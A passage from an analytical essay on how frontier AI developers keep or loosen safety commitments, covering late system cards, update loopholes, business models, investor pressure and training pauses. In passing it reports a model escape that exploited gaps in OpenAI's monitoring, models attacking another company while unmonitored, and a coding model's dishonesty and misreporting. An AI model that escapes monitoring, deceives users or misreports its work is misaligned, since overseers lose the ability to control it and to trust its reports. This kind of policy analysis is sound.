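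But automation helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to test for. GPT-4's testers needed two months to find some of its dangerous abilities, and a team with a few days would probably have missed them.

OpenAI had never promised a minimum testing time, so it did not break a commitment by shortening its tests. The reports also can't explain why its record differs from its rivals', since nobody has published comparable figures for the other companies. By August 2026, however, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, had told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported.

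### How launches get ahead of promises

Late documents are the simplest case. Customers and the press may already know a model's launch date, while the White House and Seoul commitments set no deadline for its system card. The company has a commercial reason to delay a launch for unfinished engineering work, but not for an unfinished card. In 2025, the cards for Deep Research, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 came 23, 22 and 42 days late. In 2026, Google's Deep Think update went without one for only seven days. California law required same-day reports by then, which may be why the delays have shrunk.

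Companies can also classify an update as too small to need new tests or a new report. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", and Google at first relied on its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro for the Deep Think update. Frequent releases make this easier. Suppose Halden must repeat its biology trial whenever an update raises the average score by 10 points, and it releases an update worth 6 points every month. After five months, H4 has gained 30 points without a new trial, whereas a competitor that released the same improvement in one update would have had to run one. Halden could prevent this by comparing each update with the last version it tested. It could also test at fixed intervals, as Anthropic's early policies required.

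A promise about "deployment" may not cover previews or internal use. This problem arose with Google's "experimental" Gemini 2.5 Pro and with partners' early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Similarly, at the High threshold, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers products much better than test runs.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that before the July 2026 escape, the company focused its monitoring on internal deployments and the training of its most advanced models, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor all other runs in which a model could use tools. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

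Coding models may also get special treatment, though there is little evidence for this. xAI played down Grok Code Fast 1's dishonesty partly because it didn't expect people to use the model as a general assistant. Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on their own, as coding agents do. The objection is a good one, because a coding agent that misreports its work can leave flaws in real software. But OpenAI didn't ask for an exemption for GPT-5.3-Codex on the grounds that it is a coding model.

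These habits vary by company. Late cards explain cases at three companies but none at Anthropic. OpenAI and Google have argued that an update was minor, and only xAI has excused a result by pointing to a model's use in coding. Google and Anthropic have been involved in disputes over what counts as a release, and OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. A company that finished its documents before launch and applied its rules as soon as anyone outside the company used a model would avoid most of these disputes without releasing fewer models.

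### Consumer, business and open-weight strategies

A company that sells mainly to businesses might keep better records, because corporate customers ask for documents before they buy. Anthropic fits this idea, since it sells heavily to businesses and has no late system card on record. Amodei also describes how good practices can spread. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He says he has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may name whatever practice they think will get them hired.

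Selling to businesses doesn't reliably lead developers to make stronger safety commitments. Cohere and Mistral both sell to companies, but Cohere's framework sets no conditions for halting development or deployment, and Mistral hasn't published a framework. Business customers may care a great deal about data security and reliability but have little reason to ask what a supplier would do if its model could help someone build a biological weapon.

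Consumer companies vary just as much. OpenAI, Meta and xAI all run chatbots for the general public, yet Meta has no clear breach on record and xAI has the clearest. A consumer strategy probably explains the kind of harm a company causes better than it explains whether the company keeps its commitments. xAI offered image tools to the public, and users made sexualised pictures with them, which would have been less likely if xAI had sold the tools only to banks.

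Releasing open weights more clearly affects what a company can promise than whether it keeps its promises. Meta released Muse Spark Open before the model's full safety report was ready, even though Meta can't recall the weights. Mistral also releases open models, but its missing framework was unrelated to a launch.

### Can a company afford to keep a costly promise?

A more pessimistic theory holds that the choice of product hardly matters, because the cost of building frontier models forces every developer to behave in much the same way. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht made this argument in July 2024, and Gallagher applies it to the events of 2026. It runs as follows:

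1. Staying at the frontier requires training runs that cost billions of dollars.
2. Only investors and suppliers of computing power can provide that much, and they expect a return.
3. They won't tolerate safety commitments that get in the way of the return.
4. A safety-minded company must therefore act like a profit maximiser or lose the resources it needs to compete.

Hermle and Leicht concluded that safety frameworks "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Nineteen months later, Anthropic removed its pause pledge and blamed competition. By mid-2026, all five of the largest developers had weakened their most demanding promises, so the prediction was good.

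The third step is the weakest. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, worry about the opposite problem at OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that both companies raise billions from investors who want profits and then let "self-appointed individuals" decide how much profit to sacrifice for humanity's benefit. Investors knew about these arrangements and invested anyway. But they may have assumed nobody would use this power, and a company that used it often might struggle to raise money again.

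The delays of 2026 tested the theory. OpenAI slowed work on Astra that summer and also tightened its security, which it reported had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that Anthropic announced its six-week training delay less than two weeks after its stock market debut, when new shareholders were presumably paying attention. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up half of it.

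Defenders of the theory can reply that a model that deceives its users is a bad product, so OpenAI may have cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra for ordinary commercial reasons. They can also argue that more security was a way to limit lawsuits and regulation after OpenAI's models had attacked another company. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter answered that employees would probably expose a fake pause. Outsiders can't check either claim yet.

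Mowshowitz partly agrees with Amodei's claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to do it. That seems fair, and it is enough to refute the strongest version of the argument, that investors allow no sacrifice. OpenAI's slowdown is the best counterexample, because the company had promised such a step in advance and took it when it was inconvenient.

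A weaker version of the explanation is still tenable, in which companies can accept delays of a few weeks but not delays that would lose them their competitive position. OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. No investor has yet had to accept a slowdown close to that length.

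The delays also depended mostly on executives' judgment. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) that the slowdowns were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions". Promises are supposed to make pacing predictable, but only the Astra slowdown clearly followed from one.

Pressure from investors and rivals can explain why all five companies loosened their promises to stop, but not why they behaved differently when a test went badly, since they all face it. xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 despite a result well over its limit, whereas OpenAI slowed Astra on preliminary evidence alone. Both companies needed enormous capital and had rivals close behind. But Astra was potentially far more dangerous than a coding model that lied too often, and OpenAI had just seen what its models could do unmonitored.
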